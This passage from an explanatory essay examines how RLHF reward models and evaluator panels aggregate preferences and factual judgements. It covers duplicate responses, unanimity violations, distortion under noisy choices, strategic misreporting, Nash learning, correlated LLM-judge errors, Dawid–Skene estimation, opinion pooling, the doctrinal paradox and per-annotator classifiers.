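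Their solution is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Each response is represented as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and its weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The weights of the other two responses fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

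Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighting makes the method robust, and in the Paris experiment the average scores for the three topics hardly changed when they added the copies. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and they don't claim to know how often copies cause problems in practice. Their proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, but a typical response in an RLHF dataset appears in only one comparison. Someone also has to decide how to place texts in the space, which in effect means deciding which differences count.

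### Overruling a unanimous panel

If every evaluator prefers one option to another, Borda ranks the preferred option higher, and so does a reward model that can set each score independently. But a reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates each score from features of the text, using a formula with adjustable weights. Changing a weight to improve one score changes the others too. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest such formula, a weighted sum of features, and proved that the best fit can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The result holds for the logistic loss and a broad class of similar penalties.

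*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example, to which we have added numbers. Each response has two features, which we can call detail and accuracy, and a single annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail. We look for the pair of weights with the smallest total penalty, keeping the sum of their squares at 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Annotator's value | Fitted score |
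|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers M to L, but the fitted scores put L above M. The best-fitting weights are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for accuracy, far from the annotator's own. Two of the three comparisons involve K, which differs from L and M mainly in detail, so a large weight on detail widens two big score gaps in the right direction. L and M are so alike that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

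This example limits the size of the weights by hand. With several annotators, a limit arises on its own, because a wide gap between two scores adds a heavy penalty for every annotator who prefers the lower-scoring response. This restricts how far the fit can separate responses, so it prioritizes the comparisons that affect the total penalty most.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the reversal can still happen with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks whose weights are bounded. These results don't show how often a large reward model makes the mistake. Unanimity is also rare when hundreds of people judge the same pair, so the result matters more when the "annotators" are a few written principles that guide the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive the higher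 reward.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids the problem by first ruling out any result that contradicts a unanimous preference, then applying a version of Copeland's rule. They had to build in unanimity separately because, as they also proved, a weighted-sum reward based only on majority preferences will sometimes violate it. Hollender and Kraiczy would rather keep ordinary training and change the data. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer.

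These two repairs rest on proofs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards and tests it on artificial and real preference data. The algorithm violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard fit, but it did not eliminate the violations.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A few users need the grants, and the information is very important to them. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on everyone's comparisons leads it to leave the information out.

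Suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 0 and other content at 0.1, while the remaining 20% value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0. The grant information is worth 0.2 on average and the other content only 0.08. The comparisons also depend on how reliably people choose what they value more. Gölz and colleagues assume that each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry formula, choosing x over y with probability σ(η × (value of x − value of y)), where all values lie between 0 and 1. η (eta) measures how sharply choices respond to value. At η = 0 everyone is guessing, and at a very high η even a tiny difference in value decides the choice.

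With η = 10, wealthy users pick the other content 73% of the time, and low-income users almost never do. Overall, it wins about 58% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, even though the best response is worth 2.5 times as much on average.

Gölz and colleagues call this ratio distortion and study how large it can get. If the policy picks the response with the highest reward, distortion can reach about η, and it never exceeds some constant times η². When each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee better than about η/2. So at η = 10, for any method there is some population whose best response is worth about five times as much as what the method delivers.

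In older models of voting, where people always choose the option they value more, the worst case gets worse as the number of options grows. It doesn't when choices are noisy, because noisy choices carry some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If a person picks x over y only 55% of the time, the difference probably doesn't matter much to them.

In practice, developers also limit how far the language model may move from its original behaviour. The worst case for RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. If the choice of one response in a comparison depends on the choice of the other, η no longer limits the worst case. These are worst cases for a single prompt, and a typical population may lose far less.

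When each annotator makes only one comparison, a 50–50 split between x and y could mean that half of them love x and half love y, or that all of them are indifferent. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover how the different kinds of preference are distributed. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

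### Annotators who misreport

As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda, and also when their comparisons train a reward model. If two of A's supporters falsely mark C as better than B, A gets the highest reward, just as it won the Borda count.

A paid annotator with no stake in the result has little reason to do this. It is a bigger worry when a company invites the public, or groups with competing interests, to help shape a model they will all use.

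A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a method must follow a single annotator unless it uses chance or restricts the options or preferences. Following one annotator can produce a choice that is much worse on average. Suppose that annotator values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other ten value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which is worth 1/11 on average, when B is worth almost 1, nearly eleven times as much. This ratio grows with the size of the panel.

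Drawing the annotator at random is also strategyproof, but it has the same worst case. Suppose each of the eleven annotators has a different favourite that nobody else values, and they all value a shared second choice at 0.99. Whoever is drawn picks their own favourite, so the shared choice never wins, and the winner's average value across the eleven is only 1/11.

Developers give up less to prevent manipulation if preferences are single-peaked, because they can then train the model towards the median annotator's favourite. They could instead accept a little manipulation. In automated auction design, researchers train a neural network to set the rules and penalize it for "regret", the most a bidder could gain by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that the search for profitable lies can miss some, so a system may look safe during training and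 then fail against a bidder who searches harder. The same could happen to a reward model trained this way.

### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

If the penalty determines the voting rule, developers could choose a rule first and design a penalty to match. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) did this for Copeland's rule and Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules depend only on which of two scores is higher, not on how far apart they are. Ordinary training can't work with such an abrupt yes-or-no count, so An and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve that levels off once one score is clearly ahead.

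The match with Copeland's rule is looser than the name suggests. An and colleagues proved that their measure counts wins correctly for a fixed reward function. That proof does not show that training produces Copeland's ranking, and with the eleven reviewers it would not. If we make the curve almost a sharp step, the ranking A, B, C has the smallest total penalty, because a 9-to-2 majority still contributes more comparisons than a 6-to-5 one. Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking, but Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. An and colleagues tested their penalties on artificial data, so we don't yet know how the penalties work on a full-sized language model.

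Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. Developers first train a model to predict, for any two responses, how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to prefer one to the other. They then treat training as a game in which two versions of the language model answer the same prompt, and each is trained to produce the response that annotators are more likely to prefer. The goal is a version that no opponent can beat more than half the time on average. In practice, developers improve the model by having it compete against versions of itself.

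For a single prompt, with no limit on how far training may move the model, the result is a maximal lottery over the responses. With the eleven reviewers' preferences, the model would write A most often and B least often, whereas a policy that maximizes the fitted reward would always write B. Because the method compares pairs of responses, it doesn't have to force a majority cycle into a ranking.

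Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has a worst-case distortion of about η/2, the best that any method can guarantee when each annotator makes one comparison. Unlike RLHF, it keeps this guarantee when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues point to several recent training methods that use this kind of self-play, so developers can apply the idea to open-ended text. The guarantee applies when training finds the exact solution of the game for each prompt, but self-play on a large model only approximates that solution. Nash learning also doesn't fully solve the problem of copies. Adding an exact duplicate of a response changes nothing, but adding a near-duplicate can shift the probabilities, however close the two responses are.

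## Is it easier to combine judgements of fact than preferences?

Judgements of fact are easier to combine in one respect, because a factual question has a correct answer and the evaluators' mistakes can cancel out. But they cancel out only if the evaluators make different mistakes, and a panel that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself, much as it can when it votes on preferences.

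### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 work, which described majority cycles, also contains a more hopeful result. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each evaluator independently has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Then the chance that the majority is right rises as the panel grows (keeping to odd numbers to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

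With eleven evaluators who are each right 60% of the time, we add up the chances that exactly six, seven, and so on up to eleven of them are right:

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−*k*</sup>, for *k* from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* evaluators out of eleven. The majority is right about 75% of the time, or about 98% with 101 such evaluators. If each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on one evaluator.

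Independence is the hard condition to meet. A secret ballot stops evaluators from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, their votes are still correlated if they saw the same evidence, had the same training or worked in the same noisy room. Suppose eleven reviewers all check a claim in the same reference book. On 70% of claims the book is helpful and each reviewer is right 75% of the time. On the other 30% it is misleading and each is right only 25% of the time. Each reviewer is right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 69% of the time, compared with 75% if their votes were independent. Adding reviewers can never raise this above 70%, because a large panel is almost always wrong when the book is misleading.

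The theorem also assumes that all evaluators are equally good. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time. The panel would do better to follow the most accurate evaluator, if it knows who that is.

Shared errors are a particular problem when the evaluators are language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how much the models' errors overlapped, he used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

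effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. On a second dataset, the majority did worse than the best model, with 77.7% right compared with 84.2%.

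Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, on sentences chosen partly because people disagree about them, so some of what he counts as shared error may be defensible readings that most annotators did not share. But the results are similar on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. By Kohli's formula, eleven forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, and eleven with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their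 errors were more strongly correlated.

### Estimating who is reliable

Better evaluators' answers should count for more, and their accuracy can be estimated without already knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this while working on errors in patients' records. It alternates between estimating the evaluators' error rates and estimating the true labels.

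1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by taking the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each evaluator gives each label to items of each true type. An evaluator who often mistakes harmful texts for harmless ones, but rarely does the opposite, gets two different error rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each label is for every item. To do this, multiply how common the label is overall by each evaluator's chance of answering as they did if that label were true.
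4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An evaluator who agrees with reliable colleagues gains influence, and one whose answers look random loses it. Suppose two labels are equally common, and one evaluator who is right 90% of the time disagrees with five who are right 60% of the time. The expert's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for one label, which narrowly outweigh the other five evaluators' combined odds of 1.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 7.6, to 1 for the other label.

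Dawid and Skene's method can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than chance, with five labels for each item. The method recovered 94.4% of the true labels, while majority voting recovered 87.3%. With mediocre annotators in place of the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

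A simulation of this kind has true labels by construction, and its annotators err independently, as step 3 assumes when it multiplies their probabilities. If several evaluators make the same mistake, the method treats them as reliable and their agreement as independent confirmation. Kohli tried the method on his panel, along with a vote weighted by accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when he gave the methods access to the correct answers.

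The method also can't distinguish a careless evaluator from one who applies a different standard. Suppose eleven reviewers label 100 comments as offensive or harmless. They all agree that 30 are offensive and 30 are harmless. The other 40 are jokes that reuse a slur. Eight reviewers call every joke offensive, and the other three, who belong to the group the slur targets, call every joke harmless. If the majority's labels are treated as correct, the eight reviewers made no errors and the three missed 40 of the 70 offensive comments, or 57%.

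Step 3 turns an 8-to-3 split on each joke into near certainty that the joke is offensive. The three reviewers also lose influence over comments unrelated to the slur. When one of them calls a new comment harmless, that judgement multiplies the odds that it is harmless by only 1.75, compared with 9 for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on both harmless and offensive comments. This would be the right way to treat the three if they had been denying that vitamin D deficiency weakens bones. The method treats both cases alike because it assumes that every item has one true label.

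Newer techniques make the same assumption. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, estimates error rates from how often annotators agree. It assumes that annotators are equally accurate, right more than half the time, and independent once we know the true label. If there are two possible labels and two annotators agree on 82% of items, each must be right 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But the calculation would give the same 10% error rate if neither annotator made any mistakes and their tastes differed on 18% of the items.

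Collecting more labels does not always remove disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who found that annotators kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another as the number of ratings grew, and that noise alone could not explain the disagreement. With models that predict each annotator's answer separately, the panel avoids declaring the minority wrong but still doesn't learn which answer is true.

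### Averaging probabilities

Evaluators can also say how confident they are. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A has the fewest factual errors, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares several ways of combining such probabilities into one.

Linear pooling takes an average of the evaluators' probabilities, sometimes weighted. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies the evaluators' probabilities for each possible answer, takes a root (the square root for two equally weighted evaluators), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Both methods give a 50% probability that A has the fewest errors.

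Now a fact-checker files a report that is four times as likely if A has the fewest errors as if it doesn't. Anna's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%, and Ben's from 1 to 4 to even, or 50%. The linear average of these opinions is 72%. But if the panel had pooled first and then updated its joint opinion of 50% on the report, it would have arrived at 80%. So under linear pooling, someone who controls when the report arrives can change the panel's conclusion. Logarithmic pooling gives 80% in either order.

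Logarithmic pooling has a different weakness, which appears when we split "not A" into B and C.

| Fewest errors | Anna | Ben | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| B | 16% | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| C | 4% | 64% | 34% | 22% |

Anna and Ben have not changed their minds about A, but its pooled probability has gone from 50% to 56% because the list is now more detailed. They also agree that B has a 16% chance, but the logarithmic pool puts it at 22%. As with the Borda count, whoever draws up the list of options has some influence over the result. Linear pooling avoids this because it pools each probability separately. When there are more than two possibilities, it is the only method that does so and also keeps everyone's shared opinion whenever they agree on every probability.

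Linear pooling can also make events dependent when every evaluator considers them independent. Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance to an error in A's dates and an 80% chance to an error in its figures. She considers the errors independent, so she gives a 64% chance to both. Ben also considers them independent, but his chances are 20%, 20% and 4%. The averages are 50%, 50% and 34%, whereas two independent events with 50% chances would occur together only 25% of the time. Logarithmic pooling preserves independence in this case, though Dietrich and List note that neither method does so in general.

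Neither method accounts for where the evaluators' confidence came from. If two people start from even odds, run separate tests and each arrive at 90%, their combined evidence gives odds of 9 × 9 to 1, or nearly 99%, but both kinds of average give 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases and logarithmic pooling when everyone has seen the same evidence. They think linear pooling is justifiable as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth.

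### The doctrinal paradox

So far each panel has answered one question, but factual judgements often depend on each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows.

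| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority also denies that the defendant is liable. This is the doctrinal paradox, and it resembles a majority cycle. We can describe the eleven reviewers' cycle in the same way, as three majority judgements ("A is preferable to B", "B is preferable to C" and "C is preferable to A") that can't all belong to one ranking.

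List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold does not solve the problem. They asked for a procedure that meets three conditions.

- **Universal domain.** It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgement.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the evaluators' judgements on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

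No such procedure always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed, meaning the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. This holds for any group of two or more that judges each of two separate propositions and also judges whether both are true.

For three judges, the table above is enough to prove it. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "these are not both true". Since each proposition has the support of two judges, anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of each.

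The theorem began a line of research whose later results apply well beyond courts. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) treats the field as a generalization of social choice theory, in which preferences are one kind of judgement among many.

Courts and committees still reach decisions, so they must give up one of the conditions. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on the contract and the breach, then draws the conclusion that follows. Here it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on liability and the defendant wins, but the court has no collective reasons for its ruling.

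Since these are questions of fact, we can ask which procedure is right more often. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and their errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict 61% of the time and the conclusion-based one 49%. If only one of the two conditions holds, so the defendant is not liable, the figures are 83% and 89%. The choice therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to clear a liable defendant or to hold a defendant liable wrongly.

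The premise-based procedure can also reach a conclusion that everyone rejects. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. All three oppose the plan because each rejects a different condition. But each condition has a 2-to-1 majority, so the procedure approves the plan. The procedure also gives judges a reason to lie. If Judge 1 falsely denies that there was a valid contract, the court clears the defendant, which is the verdict Judge 1 believes to be correct. Finally, somebody has to decide which propositions count as premises, and one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

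The group can also avoid inconsistency by leaving some questions undecided. With *k* propositions to vote on, it stays consistent if it accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. For the court's three propositions, that means at least eight members out of eleven, or all three judges out of three. In the contract case the judges are not unanimous on any of the propositions, so the court would have no judgement to report.

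The paradox also disappears if the evaluators can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The median evaluator then always agrees with the majority, much as with single-peaked preferences. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, though they cite doubts about whether it does.

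Averaging probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements can avoid a contradiction, but the contradiction can return when the group has to make a yes-or-no decision. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of conditions lead to a dictator for yes-or-no judgements but to linear averaging for probabilities. If we count each "yes" as 100% and each "no" as 0%, the three judges' averages are 67% for a contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for both, which is consistent. But a court has to find the defendant either liable or not liable. If it accepts everything above 50%, it again finds that there was a contract and a breach, but not both.

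### Facts and values in the same decision

Most decisions depend on both what people expect and what they want. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that pooling the evaluators' beliefs by one method and their values by another can't work in general. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, that the group adopts any belief all members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member prefers another. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member.

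Suppose Anna and Ben must decide whether to hold a referendum on a new bypass. Anna wants the bypass and is 90% sure that voters will approve it. Ben opposes it and is 90% sure that they won't. Having no referendum is worth 0 to both of them.

| | Chance that voters approve | Value if they approve | Value if they reject | Expected value of the referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 10 | −12 | 7.8 |
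| Ben | 10% | −12 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Average | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both want the referendum, but a group with their average beliefs and average values would reject it. Pooling the probabilities differently would not change this, because the average of their values for the referendum is −1 whichever side wins.

In 1995, Philippe Mongin extended the impossibility to the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, in which a person's choices reveal both their beliefs and their values. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by weakening the demand for unanimity. A group can average its members' beliefs and values separately if it has to follow their unanimous preference only when they agree about the relevant probabilities. Anna and Ben agree on the referendum only because they disagree about who will win, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds. It is hard to see why a group should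 have to follow that kind of agreement.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also uses a weaker unanimity condition, and requires the group to update its beliefs consistently as evidence arrives. He found that the group must then average values linearly and pool beliefs logarithmically, for much the same reason that the fact-checker's report was a problem for linear pooling.

It is more cautious to pool only judgements of fact and let each evaluator keep their own values. This avoids Hylland and Zeckhauser's result, which concerns groups that also form collective values, but it can still overturn a unanimous choice. If Anna and Ben both accept the pooled forecast of 50%, the referendum is worth −1 to each of them, and both now oppose it. That is an improvement if the pooled forecast is more accurate than their own, for instance because it draws on many independent polls. If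 it comes from a few language models with the same blind spots, Anna and Ben have given up their considered choices because of an error the models share.

The plan also requires someone to separate the factual questions from the rest. "Is this answer harmful?" depends on both how likely the answer is to hurt someone and how much risk is acceptable. A panel can ask evaluators about each separately, pool their estimates of likelihood, and let each evaluator apply their own limit. If Anna accepts a risk of up to 1% and Ben up to 5%, a pooled estimate of 3% leaves them disagreeing about whether to allow the answer, even if that estimate is accurate.

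## What is gained and lost by reporting each evaluator's result?

If Anna and Ben accept the same estimate of risk and still disagree, their panel can report that Anna would reject the answer and Ben would allow it. Reporting each member's result overrules nobody, and it avoids majority cycles because the report contains no collective ranking. Adding three copies of C to the eleven reviewers' list doesn't change how any reviewer ranks A, B and C, so the copies can't lift C from last place to first as they did in the Borda count. But the panel still has no decision, and whoever chose its members has a lot of influence over what the report contains.

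### What different reports leave out

Suppose two panels of five people each score an answer from 1 to 5. The first panel's scores are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the second's are 1, 1, 3, 5, 5. Both panels have a mean and median of 3, but everyone on the first panel finds the answer mediocre, while the second has two people who love it and two who think it is terrible.

Reporting the distribution, meaning how many people gave each score, is enough to tell these panels apart. (For a yes-or-no question the average is enough, since an average of 0.4 among five people means that two said yes.) But a distribution doesn't show who gave which score, which matters when the panel judges more than one answer. Suppose the second panel gives another answer two 1s, one 3 and two 5s. The distributions don't show whether the same two people dislike both answers. If they do, neither answer is any use to them. But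 if the people who gave the first answer 1 gave the other one 5, and vice versa, offering both would give four of the five something they love.

Counting how often reviewers put each option first, second or third has a similar weakness. The table compares the eleven reviewers with another panel of the same size.

| Ranking | Original panel | Other panel |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 |
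| B, A, C | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 |

On both panels, five reviewers put A first, two put it second and four put it last. B's counts are also the same on both panels, as are C's, so B wins the Borda count on both. But the original panel has a majority cycle, while on the other panel A beats both B and C by 6 to 5. A reader needs the full rankings, or at least the head-to-head results, to see the difference.

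A panel can also break its results down by group. This is useful when groups differ, but it hides disagreement within them. If the two women on the divided panel gave 1 and 5, and the three men gave 1, 3 and 5, then both groups have a mean of 3, just as they would on the panel where everybody gave a 3.

Signed opinions give the reader the most information because they include reasons. In the contract case, a count of verdicts shows only that two of the three judges ruled for the defendant. Their separate opinions show that one found no breach and the other found no valid contract.

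### Predicting each annotator's answer

Developers of classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories such as "hateful" and "harmless") often train them on the majority's label for each text. Labelers often disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores of 27% for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in online comments, and 46% for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. On this scale, 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority labels silence minority views on subjects such as toxicity and leave a view that is typically Western, white and male.

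Majority labels can also contradict each other, because different people label different texts. Suppose 6 of 18 annotators always consider a certain phrase hateful, the other 12 never do, and three annotators picked at random label each post that contains it. About a quarter of these posts will get at least two annotators from the group of six and be labeled hateful. The rest won't, even if the posts are otherwise alike. Every annotator is consistent, but a model trained on the majority labels gets contradictory examples.

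Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models on the individual labels instead. Their main dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three annotators from a pool of 18 had judged whether each post was hate speech. The researchers started from BERT, a language model that can represent a text as a list of 768 numbers.

1. The shared language model turns a post into its list of numbers.
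2. Each annotator has a separate final layer, which uses those numbers to predict that annotator's label.
3. Training compares the predictions with the labels the annotators actually gave, and adjusts both the final layers and the shared model to reduce the errors. It skips annotators who didn't label the post.

The result is 18 predictions for every post, including ones for people who never saw it. The researchers compared this design with three others. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and raises few false alarms.

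| Design | F1 for the majority label | F1 for individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels only | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared model, one final layer for everyone | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared model, a final layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The two F1 columns measure different tasks, so they can't be compared with each other. The researchers calculated the majority-label figures by taking a vote among the 18 predictions. This vote combines the annotators' judgements, but only at the end, so a developer who wants the separate predictions can leave it out. Training 18 separate models did badly because some annotators had labelled too few posts. With a shared model, each annotator's layer benefits from what the model learned from everyone else's labels.

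The advantage was less clear on GoEmotions, where Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested six emotions with 82 annotators. Their design did better than the standard model on two emotions and worse on four, though the ranges of results largely overlapped. When they kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four. So predicting each annotator's labels loses little accuracy on the majority label, but doesn't reliably improve it.

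The spread of the model's predictions for individual annotators tracked the real annotators' disagreement about a post better than two standard measures of a model's confidence did. The spread is 0 if all the predictions agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A website could therefore send the posts with the largest spread to a human moderator, although the model also made some errors on posts where its predictions agreed.

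### How well models know individual annotators

A model can predict the majority well without knowing much about any one annotator. The Learning With Disagreements competition tested knowledge of individual annotators more directly by asking teams to predict how particular annotators would label particular texts. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for four datasets. In the table, the error for the two rating-scale tasks is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale, and for the other two tasks it is the share of labels the system got wrong.

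| Task | Annotators | Error of the best system | Error when always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Decide whether a reply is ironic | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Rate how far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Only the winning team did significantly better on irony than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on the two tasks where the same four people had labelled every item and written a short explanation for each label. The three best teams on those tasks all used the explanations, so explanations may help models as well as human readers.

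A system can also beat the constant guess just by understanding the texts, so these gaps don't show how much it learned about the annotators. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, provides better evidence. It gave a language model as many of an annotator's past labels as possible before asking for the next one. Its developers found that these examples greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic traits made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model, however, predicted better when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

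The competition tested only annotators whose labels had also appeared in the training data, so it gives no evidence that a system can predict the views of somebody new. A company would need that ability to use a few hundred annotators to represent millions of users.

Models trained on individual evaluators' labels also need data that shows which labels came from the same person. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun compared a set of models trained on individual labels with a single model trained on the distribution of labels. On a dataset of abusive conversations labelled by eight identifiable annotators, the individual models predicted the distribution better, with an error of 0.68 against 0.98. On a hate speech dataset that didn't show who gave which label, they did worse, with an error of 0.97 against 0.76. The datasets also differed in size,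 so anonymity may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Committees that publish their members' views

Annotators usually label texts alone, but committee members talk to each other and may care what outsiders think of them. A court that issues a majority opinion with signed dissents avoids much of the confusion that separate opinions caused in the early US Supreme Court. The majority opinion settles the case, and the dissents show who disagreed and why. Central banks must also decide how much to publish.

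The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, offers unusually good evidence because its rules changed unexpectedly. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed nobody kept a record of the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended this to new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

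Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would discourage members from voicing "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this by recording whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes did not change, which Meade and Stasavage had expected because the Fed had published votes all along. The lack of change in votes makes it less likely that members had come to agree with Greenspan more.

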